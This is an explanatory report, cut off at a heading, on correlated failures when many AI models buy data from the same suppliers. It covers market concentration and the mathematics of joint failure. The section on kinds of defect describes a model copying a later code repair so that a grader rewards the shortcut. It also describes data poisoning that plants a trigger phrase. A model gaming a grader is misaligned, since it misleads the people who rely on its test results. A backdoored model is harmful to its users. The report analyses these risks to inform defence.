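# Correlated failures when many AI models depend on the same licensed data suppliers

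## What data suppliers sell and what it means for models to fail together

Companies that develop large AI models buy some of their training data from outside suppliers. These suppliers sell curated data, which people have selected, written, labelled or graded for training or testing a model, rather than text that software collects in bulk from the web. Rival developers often use the same supplier. Using public documents, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that Scale AI, one of the older large firms in the trade, had prepared or labelled data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They warn that chokepoints in a supply chain can turn a local shock into a general one. With curated data, a mistake, a slant or a break-in at one supplier might cause many models from competing companies to fail together.

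### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens, part of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A newly pretrained model can continue a text fluently but is not yet very good at following instructions.

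Post-training is meant to fix that, and developers do it in several ways. They can train the model to reproduce examples of good answers. They can have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which one people prefer, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. They can also have the model attempt a task many times, with a grader scoring each attempt and an algorithm making the successful strategies more likely. This last method, reinforcement learning, needs attempts that differ in score, because the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

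Bought data enters at both stages. Anthropic's summary answers yes to the question whether it licensed datasets from rightsholders, and yes again for private datasets from other third parties; it names no supplier. Purchases probably matter most in post-training, where the quantities are far smaller. One training team told Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade, that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite capable in a specialised field. Two hundred faulty records are a vanishing share of ten trillion tokens and two per cent of ten thousand examples. (A small share does not guarantee a small effect, but it is a reason to look at post-training first.)

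### What developers buy

Some suppliers sell archives that were created for other purposes. *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers*, by Mascarenhas, describes Protege, a New York broker that cleans up data from medical labs, production studios and soccer leagues and sells access to it. Other archives are sold outright. In August 2026 Google paid $10 million for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The losing bidder was Mercor, itself a data supplier.

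Most of what data suppliers sell is made to order by people. To produce an expert-written answer, an accountant might complete a tax return for a fictitious client and explain each entry. To produce a preference rating, a nurse might read two replies to a question about mixing medicines and mark the safer one. This work takes many people. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

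A grading rubric breaks a judgement into separate conditions. In an example from Huxiu, a boss says only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week, and the model has to work out who and when from old messages, then book the trip. Checking that an email was sent isn't enough, since it may have gone to the wrong person or lacked its attachment, so experts write out what a good result requires. Some tasks have more than a hundred conditions.

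A training environment is a simulated workplace or website with tasks and a grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates and the grader checks its answer. Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and an elaborate copy of Slack can cost $300,000.

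Suppliers also make benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that for one recent test suite, Mercor had 256 professionals, including former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers, each spend five to ten days building simulated firms with files and working software. The same simulated firm can be used for training or testing, so a model can learn a mistake from a faulty grader and then have that mistake marked correct by the same grader in testing.

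Structured records are the oldest product that data suppliers sell. A credit file, for example, lists a borrower's loans, balances and missed payments, and lenders train models on these files to estimate who will default. Most of these models are simpler than those that write text, but two lenders whose models learned from the same wrong entries can end up with the same mistakes, just as two AI developers can when they train on the same faulty data.

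### Four degrees of sharing

"They use the same supplier" can mean very different things. Suppose that two developers, North and South, both buy from one firm.

In the loosest case, they share only the supplier. North orders contract-law tasks for its exclusive use and South orders spreadsheet tasks. No record appears in both models' training data. Such arrangements are common. Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told Huxiu that some datasets go to a single developer and others to several. But two founders of environment companies separately told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one.

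North and South may also share workers or instructions. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked document from the supplier Surge AI that listed sites workers on a Claude project should use and sites they should avoid. That list was for one customer's project, but if a supplier gave North's and South's workers the same list, both datasets would rely on the same sources even if they shared no records.

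The two developers could also buy the same dataset, such as a non-exclusive set of 10,000 tax questions in which 200 of the answers rely on last year's threshold.

North and South buy the same dataset from the same supplier, but they may not both train on its defective records. North trains on 4,000 questions picked at random, about 80 of them bad. South pays a second accountant to solve every question without seeing the key, and discards all 200 bad questions because the accountant's answers differ from the key. Only North's model learns the wrong threshold. If South had kept even 50 bad questions, both models would have learned it. Whether North had used the same 50 would hardly matter, because the same mistake caused all of them. If South's second accountant had worked from the supplier's outdated guide, the check would have missed the errors.

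Models can also share defects without sharing a supplier. Two suppliers may license the same archive, or have the same AI model write and grade their tasks. Dagher reports that suppliers now use leading models for both jobs, and that Mercor spends more on running them than on its own staff. So a count of suppliers can overstate or understate the sharing that matters. Provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed it, would settle the question, but it is easily lost because buyers rework what they buy. Huxiu describes developers turning 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying their form.

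### Three kinds of defect

The outdated tax threshold is an honest error that everyone involved would correct on sight. Errors in graders are harder to see than errors in answers. One flaw that Barber and Denain's interviewees watch for is a coding task that gives the model access to later versions of the code, so it can copy the repair instead of working it out. The copied repair passes the test, and the grader rewards it. Two developers who bought the same environment would both reward this shortcut. Well-known tests have faults too. According to Huxiu, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and a check of 138 of its problems found real faults in 59.4% of them.

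Systematic bias skews records in the same direction, though each record may look acceptable on its own. For example, if raters consistently prefer confident answers to hedged ones, no single rating is wrong, but a model trained on all of them will sound more confident than it should. Reviewers can detect this only by examining the whole set, with some idea of what an unbiased set would look like.

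In a deliberate compromise, which researchers call data poisoning, someone alters the data to make the trained model misbehave. The attacker may be an intruder or one of the supplier's workers. Unlike an accident, an attack can be designed to pass the buyer's checks and to take effect only when the model receives a particular phrase, so the attacker can choose when the model fails. A thief who copies a dataset without changing it harms the supplier and its customers, but this kind of breach is not a compromise in this sense, because models trained on the data behave as before.

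### Failing together

Failures are correlated when several models fail on the same inputs, or at the same time, more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two models each miss 10 questions out of 100. If their mistakes were independent, about one question would be missed by both models. If both miss the same eight, something connects the mistakes, though it may only be that those questions are hard.

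A common cause is a single defect that makes several systems fail together. Two smoke alarms on one electrical circuit, for example, both fail if the fuse blows, so the second alarm adds less protection than it appears to. A common cause is only one possible explanation for correlated failures, so the correlation alone does not prove that shared data produced them.

The word monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to describe several decision-makers using the same system, or systems that share components such as training data. The term describes dependence, which may do no harm for years. The study measured how often the same individuals get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. On standard fairness tests, sharing training data reliably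 made this worse. Building on the same large pretrained model gave mixed results, which depended largely on how each user adapted it.

### The argument, and what would count against it

The case for worrying about shared suppliers has four premises:

1. Many developers share few data suppliers.
2. A supplier's defects survive the buyers' checks.
3. Models trained on the same defect fail alike.
4. Failing together is worse than failing separately.

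Therefore one supplier's defect could make many deployed models fail together, and do more harm than the same number of unconnected failures.

All four claims are matters of degree, and the argument is only as strong as the weakest of them. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth believes that correlated failures occur but has no particular reason to worry about them.

Purchase records could undermine the claim that developers rely on a few suppliers if they showed developers spreading their orders widely or buying mainly exclusive data. There are signs of both. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 young companies selling environments, most of them under exclusive contracts. Dagher, however, cites an industry count in which four US firms hold over 75% of the market. Both counts can be true if most of the young companies are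 small. Outsiders cannot easily check this because public documents leave out private deals, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge.

The most direct test of buyers' checks would be to plant known errors in a delivery and count how many the buyer catches. A high catch rate for all three kinds of defect would resolve much of the worry. Huxiu reports that developers have begun to train models with and without a purchased dataset, compare the results, and blacklist suppliers whose data is bad. This method catches data that lowers test scores, but it works much less well when the test contains the same defect as the data or when the defect affects only rare inputs. Models could still fail together if a single serious defect got through.

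The claim that shared data makes models fail alike would be weakened if models from different developers, trained on the same faulty records, shared no more mistakes than similar models trained without those records. This could well happen, because the developers start from different pretrained models and mix in different data, which may reduce the defect's effect in one model but not in another. A second test is to remove the faulty records and retrain the models. If their mistakes overlap as much as before, the records did not cause the overlap.

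A fair comparison of the harm from separate and shared failures holds the total number of failures fixed. If ten lenders each wrongly refuse a different applicant, every applicant can still borrow from the other nine. If all ten wrongly refuse the same person, that person cannot borrow at all. Evidence against the premise that shared failures are worse would come from settings where harm depends only on the number of failures, or where a failure that affects everyone at once gets noticed and repaired sooner. Theoretical work supports both possibilities, that shared systems do harm and that they don't. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), show that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions but need not, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Peng and Garg in which monoculture helps applicants find a suitable match.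 In practice, the total number of failures can also change. A large supplier with good quality control may sell better data than its customers could make or find elsewhere, and a developer might reasonably accept failures that coincide with its rivals' if there are fewer of them.

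## How concentrated the market for curated data is

A few suppliers appear to receive most of the money that AI developers spend on curated data, and the largest of them sell to several rival developers. Both facts are hard to measure because the companies are private and their contracts are confidential. The risk of shared defects depends more on how many developers use the same supplier than on the supplier's size. For example, a supplier with a tenth of the market and five large customers can pass a mistake to more developers than a supplier with half the market and one customer.

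### The main suppliers in late 2026

The most recent figures are for Mercor, which began in 2023 as a hiring service. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as two newer ones, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The figures come from a financial document that The Information reported on in July and that 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

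The 91% figure measures how much Mercor depends on model developers, not the reverse. OpenAI could account for a large part of Mercor's revenue while getting only a small part of its training data from Mercor.

On November 10, 2026 Mercor announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier. Its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. The company now wants to sell to ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. In the funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor co-founder Foody (2026) says that both kinds of customer "draw on the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". Foody presents this as an advantage, and it probably is, but it also means that a flaw in those methods could reach both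 kinds of customer.

Mercor claims on its sales page, *Frontier data for frontier AI*, that its users include the top five AI labs and six of the "Mag 7", seven very large American technology companies. The list of known customers mostly supports this. However, Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

Surge AI may be as large as Mercor. Huxiu cites a Forbes interview that put Surge's 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion, about twice Mercor's half-year figure but from much earlier in the boom. Anthropic is known to be a customer from leaked instructions for workers on a Claude project. Scale AI, the older rival, was valued at more than $29 billion when Meta invested in it in 2025.

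Several other suppliers compete with these three. Turing sells packs of data for coding, science and finance. Handshake AI recruits experts through its academic network. Snorkel AI raised $350 million in September at a $3.5 billion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Brokers such as Protege, which deal in existing archives, compete for only part of the same budget.

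Valuations are a poor guide to how much data a company sells. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a supplier with only $30 million in orders. In September 2026, UniPat, another Chinese supplier and less than a year old, was discussing raising about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to Huxiu. Alibaba would reportedly lead the round and Tencent would take part, so two rival model developers would own stakes in the same supplier.

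Chinese developers differ considerably in how much data they buy. Huxiu reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba increased their outside purchases this year, that DeepSeek created a position for data purchasing, and that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, buys very little. The developers' known suppliers are mostly Chinese firms such as UniPat and Humanlaya, but that may change. According to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers. A defect in Mercor's data could then affect both Chinese and foreign models, whose data markets have been fairly separate.

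There are also few large buyers. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, describes a handful of AI developers as the dominant customers for training environments, with Anthropic apparently the largest buyer of those for coding and computer use. A supplier therefore needs only four or five contracts to reach most of the leading models.

### Measuring concentration from public documents

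Cen and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to map these relationships. They searched Google for the partnerships and deals of 36 AI model providers, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, recording the two parties, the type of relationship, which party was the source, and whether the deal was only proposed. The researchers checked 50 of the entries by hand. Forty-five were right on every point they checked, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status.

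They then merged repeated reports of the same tie within a month, dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, and measured how unevenly the remaining ties were spread among companies.

Take a market with four suppliers, whose sales are $70 million, $10 million, $10 million and $10 million. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared market shares:

0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52

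The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the chance that two dollars of spending, picked at random, went to the same supplier, so it is a natural measure of reliance on shared sources. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives about 1.9, so this market is roughly as concentrated as one with two equal firms.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal firms' sales are. The average difference in sales between two firms picked at random, where the same firm can be picked twice, is $22.5 million. Dividing that by $50 million, which is twice the average firm's sales, gives a Gini of 0.45. A value of 0 means that all firms have equal sales, and a value close to 1 means that one firm among many has nearly all the sales. The Gini and the HHI can give sharply different results. For example, if two firms split a market evenly, the Gini is 0 and the HHI is 0.5.

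Cen and colleagues apply both measures to ties instead of sales, with these results:

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Ties held by the top tenth | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |

The data layer is the least concentrated of the three layers on every measure. Its ties are still distributed very unequally, but its HHI of 0.026 is the same as that of a market with 38 equal-sized companies. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the premise that many developers share few suppliers.

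The main reason not to take this figure at face value is that it counts every tie equally, whether the tie is worth $100,000 or $100 million. If eleven suppliers had three customers each, and one sold $600 million of data while the others sold $3 million each, the largest would have 9% of the ties and 95% of the revenue. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would give a higher figure.

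The industry count that Dagher cites gives an idea of how much higher. If four US firms hold 75% of the market, the HHI is lowest when they split that share equally, and even then it is about 0.14, more than five times the figure for ties. (Dagher's number may not be reliable either. It depends on what its compilers counted as the market.)

It is also unclear whether the figure measures concentration among buyers or sellers, because the data layer includes both. The companies that link the most separate groups within it are Google, OpenAI, Snowflake, Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI mainly buy curated data, and Snowflake sells software for storing and analysing it. The data suppliers Mercor, Surge and Scale are not in the top ten. The ranking is partly a result of the method, since a search that starts from model developers will find many ties to them. So the 0.026 might describe a few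 buyers dealing with many suppliers, or a few suppliers whose deals are seldom reported in the press.

Two smaller problems mainly affect the data on suppliers. The search was in English, so it probably missed many Chinese deals. It also recorded each tie as of the date of the source document, so ties that have since ended still count. For example, the map includes Scale AI's work for Google based on a report from June 2025, but Scale's relations with its customers changed that month.

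### What happened when Meta bought 49% of Scale AI

That month Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Scale's other customers included Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which all compete with Meta. A developer's data orders reveal much about what it wants its next model to do, and these customers did not want Meta to see theirs. Kourabi and Patel report that the customers moved their most sought-after work elsewhere for this reason. Some of Scale's staff joined Meta's superintelligence group. Scale kept some data contracts and continued to produce evaluations, but it no longer served the leading developers to the same extent.

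The best-known data supplier lost much of its business with the leading developers over a conflict of interest, and those developers kept working on new models. One reading of this is that buyers can switch suppliers. They could presumably also leave over bad data, and a supplier who knows this has a strong reason to check its work.

Scale's customers left for the same reason at the same time, and many of them seem to have gone to the same suppliers. Kourabi and Patel say that business was already shifting towards Surge before the deal. By July 2026, Mercor's customers included Anthropic as well as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both part of companies that had used Scale. Even Meta, which owned nearly half of Scale, was buying from Mercor until the breach. The departures therefore reduced reliance on Scale without clearly reducing the overlap between developers' suppliers. It is not public how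 much of the lost work went to Surge, to Mercor and to the dozens of new environment companies.

Mercor's customers did not all react to its breach in the same way. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach. Yet Mercor's revenue for the half-year that included the breach exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, so its other large customers cannot all have left.

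In both cases the reason to leave was public. Customers get no such warning of a wrong answer key or a faulty grader, and their models may have trained on it by the time they find it. Ending a contract stops future deliveries but doesn't fix the data already in use. Being able to switch therefore protects customers better from a supplier they know is bad than from an unnoticed mistake by a good one.

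### Multiple suppliers, exclusive data and work done in-house

Developers rarely rely on one supplier. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all used both Scale and Mercor. Buyers usually spread their orders to keep prices down and to avoid being stranded if one supplier fails, but this can make correlated failures more likely because developers end up with more suppliers in common.

Suppose that four developers each need 8,000 training tasks, and four suppliers can each provide 8,000. If each developer uses a different supplier, a defect at one supplier affects one model, which gets all its tasks from that supplier. If every developer splits its order equally among the four, the same defect affects all four models, but only a quarter of each model's tasks come from the faulty supplier. Each supplier has a quarter of the market in both cases. Splitting orders helps when sound data from the other three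 suppliers can outweigh the bad data. It helps much less if the faulty supplier is the only one covering a subject, such as insurance claims, because nothing in the other suppliers' data corrects the error.

Exclusive data is a stronger objection, since most of the environment companies that Kourabi and Patel counted work under exclusive contracts. Buyers want exclusivity to gain an advantage over competitors. Invisible Technologies, which sells training environments, argues that if OpenAI and a competitor train on the same fund-accounting environment, neither gains an advantage in that field. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive access costs four to five times as much as non-exclusive access. Invisible gives the same figure but may only be repeating theirs.

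Not every developer can pay that premium. Barber and Denain mention a 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. A buyer with that budget can insist on exclusive access to the best material. A small company adapting an open model for hospitals or law firms will more often have to take what others can also buy. If so, the many smaller models are more likely to share identical data than the few most advanced ones.

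Exclusivity also covers only the finished data, so suppliers can reuse the same workers, instructions and checking software for several customers. Foody's description of Mercor's shared network suggests that this reuse accounts for much of the business's efficiency.

Developers can avoid suppliers altogether by making their own data. Huxiu cites a person familiar with DeepSeek who says nine-tenths of its researchers work on data. Teams at Chinese developers sometimes label examples while they wait for computing time. Anthropic sends engineers into client companies to map their procedures and install its systems, which gives it some of the knowledge it would otherwise need to buy from experts. Making data in-house is probably the best protection against defects in a supplier's data, but developers that do so tend to buy outside data too, because no company's staff covers every profession.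 Mercor estimates that the leading developers have so far obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need. Mercor sells data and so has an incentive to give a low figure, though its sales have been growing quickly.

Synthetic data, which an AI model writes, also reduces the need for hired experts, but it may only replace dependence on a shared supplier with dependence on a shared model. Huxiu relays unconfirmed reports that some suppliers get experts to put their names to synthetic data. A developer that buys from two such suppliers to diversify its data might be paying both for output from the same model.

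Mercor forecasts that start-ups and large companies will bring in more of its revenue than foundation-model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Its income would then be more diverse, but the models would still depend on Mercor as much as before. Its fundraising documents already list Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl as customers, and each bank or investment firm that trains a model with the same experts and methods adds another model that the same mistake could affect.

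### How often suppliers sell the same data twice

Selling identical records to several developers is the form of sharing that would most directly make their models err alike, and suppliers clearly offer it. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* lists datasets that customers can license immediately for post-training, including one with 3,558 tasks. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises training data, tests and environments made by the same experts who work for its leading customers. Turing lets customers choose standard packs or order their own, and Scale AI offers ready-made datasets and environments for AI agents.

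Ready-made data can noticeably change how a model behaves. Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen*, another supplier's sales page, reports an experiment with an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 72 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,540 business tasks, the model consulted the knowledge base before changing anything in 81.5% of new tasks, up from 49.6%. Two companies that trained on those tasks might well both get this good habit, and a faulty grader could teach both a bad one in the same way.

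Suppliers have a financial reason to sell the same material more than once. After selling a customer 100,000 contract-law tasks, a supplier has to pay experts to cover another branch of law before it can sell that customer more. Selling the old tasks to a different developer costs almost nothing. Mahapatra of Mercor told Huxiu that when a supplier is allowed to sell a dataset to several customers, it can spread the cost of experts, software and checking across their orders. But suppliers have few customers, and a supplier that quietly resold data a customer believed to be exclusive would risk losing that customer.

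A catalogue shows that a dataset is for sale, but not whether two rivals bought it. No public source gives the number of licences sold for any of these datasets, the share of a supplier's revenue that comes from non-exclusive sales, or the names of the buyers. The leading developers may buy almost nothing off the shelf and leave the catalogues to smaller companies, or several of them may train on the same few thousand coding tasks. The evidence therefore reasonably supports the premise that developers share suppliers, and the workers and methods behind them, but nobody outside the trade can yet say whether they also share the same records.

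Even complete sales records would not be enough to measure how much purchased data two models share, because buyers discard and rework some of what they buy. Measuring this overlap would take information from both developers.

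## How to calculate the chance that several models fail at once

Outsiders cannot see how much purchased data rival models share, but they can calculate how much a given amount of sharing would matter. A shared defect can cause nearly all the failures that affect a whole group of models at once, even if it is barely noticeable when comparing any two of them.

### Two models

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two models, meaning the share of cases that each gets wrong. If their errors are independent, the joint failure rate (the share of cases that both get wrong) is p₁ times p₂. The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how far the errors depart from independence. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same cases. In general:

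joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from coincidence. The second is the overlap beyond that, and the square root in it scales ρ to the two error rates.

If two models each miss 10 questions out of 100 and have eight of those misses in common, the chance that both miss a given question is 0.08. If their failures were independent, that chance would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A correlation of ρ between their failures adds ρ × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.09ρ. Since 0.01 + 0.09ρ = 0.08, ρ is about 0.78.

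The joint failure rate can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because two models can't both fail more often than the better one fails. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.5% of cases, and the most that could coincide is 5%, so the joint failure rate can vary tenfold with no change in either model's accuracy. Even at that maximum, ρ is only 0.69, because the weaker model also makes mistakes of its own. (There is a lower limit too. It is zero unless the error rates add up to more than 100%, when some overlap is unavoidable.)

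Models with less correlated errors can still fail together more often if one of them has a higher error rate. Suppose a company wants a second model to check one that errs in 10% of cases. Candidate A also errs in 10% of cases, and its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the original model's. Candidate B errs in 25% of cases, with a correlation of 0.2. The joint failure rate is 4.6% with A and 5.1% with B, so A is the slightly better checker despite its higher correlation.

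### The homogenization ratio

Joint failure rates are hard to compare between groups of models, because inaccurate models fail together often even without a shared cause. *Picking on the Same Person* therefore introduced a ratio, which measures what the study calls outcome homogenization. For k models with error rates p₁ to pₖ:

H = observed joint failure rate ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

H is 1 if the models fail together as often as independent models would, and 0 if they never all fail on the same case. The two models with eight shared misses fail together at a rate of 0.08, compared with 0.01 expected for independent models, so their H is 0.08 ÷ 0.01 = 8.

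The highest possible H depends on the error rates. In an example from the study's appendix, two classifiers both get Alice and Bob wrong and Angelique and Bernardo right. Their errors overlap completely, but H is only 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. If two models with 10% error rates overlapped completely, H would be 10. The ratio works best for comparing groups of the same size and similar accuracy.

The calculation also requires some joint failures to count. Bommasani and colleagues initially tested their image models on four tasks using photographs of celebrities, including spotting eyeglasses and spotting neckties. The models so rarely got those two tasks wrong that nobody was misclassified on all four, which would have made H zero, so the researchers dropped them.

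### Ten models and one supplier

Engineers who design safety equipment have long had to deal with larger groups of components that can fail together. Their most common method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to the lecture slides of Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It divides each component's failures into those that strike it alone and those that strike every component at once. Applied to data suppliers, it gives:

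joint failure rate = c + (1−c)qᵏ

Here c is the share of cases in which the supplier's defect makes all k models fail, and q is the chance that a given model fails by itself in any other case.

Take ten models that each fail in 5% of cases. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about once in 10¹³ cases. Suppose instead that one of those five percentage points comes from a shared supplier. Then c, the chance of a shared failure, is 0.01, and q, each model's chance of failing independently when there is no shared failure, must be 0.0404 to keep its total at 5%. All ten models now fail together in 1% of cases, almost entirely because of c, since 0.0404¹⁰ is negligible. Adding an eleventh model that depends on the same supplier would leave the figure at 1%.

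Testing the models one at a time would not reveal the change, because each model's accuracy is unchanged. Comparing them in pairs would reveal only a little. Any two models fail together in 1.16% of cases, compared with 0.25% if they were independent, which is a correlation of about 0.19. Someone who saw that number could reasonably conclude that the ten models were fairly diverse.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine the joint failure rate. For example, suppose three models each miss 10 questions out of 100, and each pair has two misses in common. All three models miss 2% of the questions if every pair shares the same two misses, but none if each pair shares a different two. The error rates and the correlation of 0.11 between each pair are the same in both cases. Pricing bundles of loans from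 pairwise correlations has the same problem.

The only way to find the joint failure rate is to count joint failures, and this takes a fairly large test. Ruling out a rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes about 300 randomly chosen cases with no joint failure. When Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all of them missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A calculation from pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. A few very hard problems might also explain the excess.

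### How much the assumptions matter

The jump from once in 10¹³ cases to 1% is so large partly because ten independent models almost never all fail together. With three models and a majority vote, the same shared defect only doubles the failure rate, from about 0.7% to 1.5%, though that is still a serious loss of reliability.

The example also assumes that a fifth of each model's failures have a shared cause. For safety equipment, the checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of component and the precautions taken. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) says the beta factor is still the default method in safety standards like this one. If only 1% of the ten models' failures had a shared cause, all ten would fail in about one case in 2,000. There is no comparable checklist for AI models. *More Agents, More Reliable?*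 (2026) applies the method to three AI agents that vote on an answer. Because the true shared fraction is unknown, the paper varies it to see how the result changes.

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause disables every component. This is too pessimistic for purchased data, because buyers discard some of it. Suppose the supplier's defect affects 2% of cases, and each of the ten developers independently has a 50% chance of removing it before training. Each model still fails in 5% of cases overall, but all ten now fail together in only about 0.003%. If the developers all used the same checking software, they would all catch the defect or all miss it, and the figure would return to 1%. Using different checks therefore makes a joint failure much less likely, even if none of the checks is very good.

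### Two suppliers instead of one

Suppose five of the ten models switch to a second supplier, whose defect also affects 1% of cases, independently of the first supplier's defect. All ten models fail only where the two defects overlap, which is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of cases. But either supplier's defect now affects half the models, so the chance that a defect affects at least half of them rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

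In every row of this table, each model fails in 5% of cases:

| Arrangement | All ten fail | Five or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| No shared supplier | about 1 in 10¹³ | 0.006% |
| One supplier | 1% | 1% |
| One supplier, independent checks by each buyer | 0.003% | 1.3% |
| Two suppliers, five models each | 0.01% | 2% |

All four arrangements have the same average number of failures, one model in every two cases. Adding a second supplier makes total failure a hundred times rarer but makes it twice as likely that half the models fail. This helps only if ten simultaneous failures do more than twice as much harm as five.

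The figure of 0.01% is correct only if the suppliers' defects are unrelated. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause, such as shared staff, procedures or software. Moving five models to a second supplier removes one coupling factor, but others may remain. If half of each supplier's defects came from an archive that both had licensed, all ten models would fail in about 0.5% of cases, fifty times the figure in the table. Better quality control at the supplier instead makes the root cause rarer, so it reduces separate failures as well as joint ones.

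### Same data, separate training

Developers that buy the same dataset still train their own models on it, and training involves chance. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, examines whether this randomness is enough to make the models' errors independent when they make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

Chance enters a model's training through the sample, meaning which records ended up in the dataset, and through the seed, a random number that determines such things as the model's starting weights and the order in which it processes the examples. Suppose a lender's model has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a particular applicant. At one extreme, this chance comes entirely from the sample. One dataset in ten is misleading about people like this applicant, and a model trained on it refuses them whatever the seed. Ten lenders that share a dataset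 then all refuse the applicant with probability 10%, and retraining on the same data doesn't change the outcome. At the other extreme, the chance comes entirely from the seed. Every dataset is adequate, but one seed in ten produces a model that wrongly refuses the applicant. Ten lenders with independently chosen seeds then all refuse with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

A single lender's error rate is 10% in both situations, so the lender can't use it to tell which one it is in. Retraining the model several times on the same data gives some indication, because a decision that changes between runs must depend on the random seed.

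Real training falls somewhere between the extremes. The paper proves a guarantee for training methods that are replicable, which means that with the same seed they usually give the same result on two different samples. Let r be the chance that they don't, and let w be the chance that a single training run gets the applicant wrong, which has to be below one half. Then for a share of at least 1 − √r of all datasets, the chance that k models trained on the same dataset all fail is at most:

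(2w + √r)ᵏ

With w at 5% and r at 1%, the chance that k models all fail at once is at most 0.2ᵏ for at least 90% of datasets. That is 0.8% for three models and about one in ten million for ten. If changing the dataset hardly affects a method's results, most of its errors must come from the random seed, and each developer draws its own. This is why a method can give stable results across datasets but varied results on a single dataset.

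The guarantee does not cover the remaining datasets, which make up as much as 10% of the total in this example. It also requires a lot of data, because the amount a replicable method needs grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/r², which is 10,000 here. Cohen and colleagues conclude that training each model on separate data is more practical unless there are very many models or a developer wants replicability for other reasons.

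Sharing a pretrained model has a similar effect to sharing a sample. If several companies adapt the same open model, their versions all share its weaknesses, and using different random seeds in later training may not remove them.

### A rare group missing from the data

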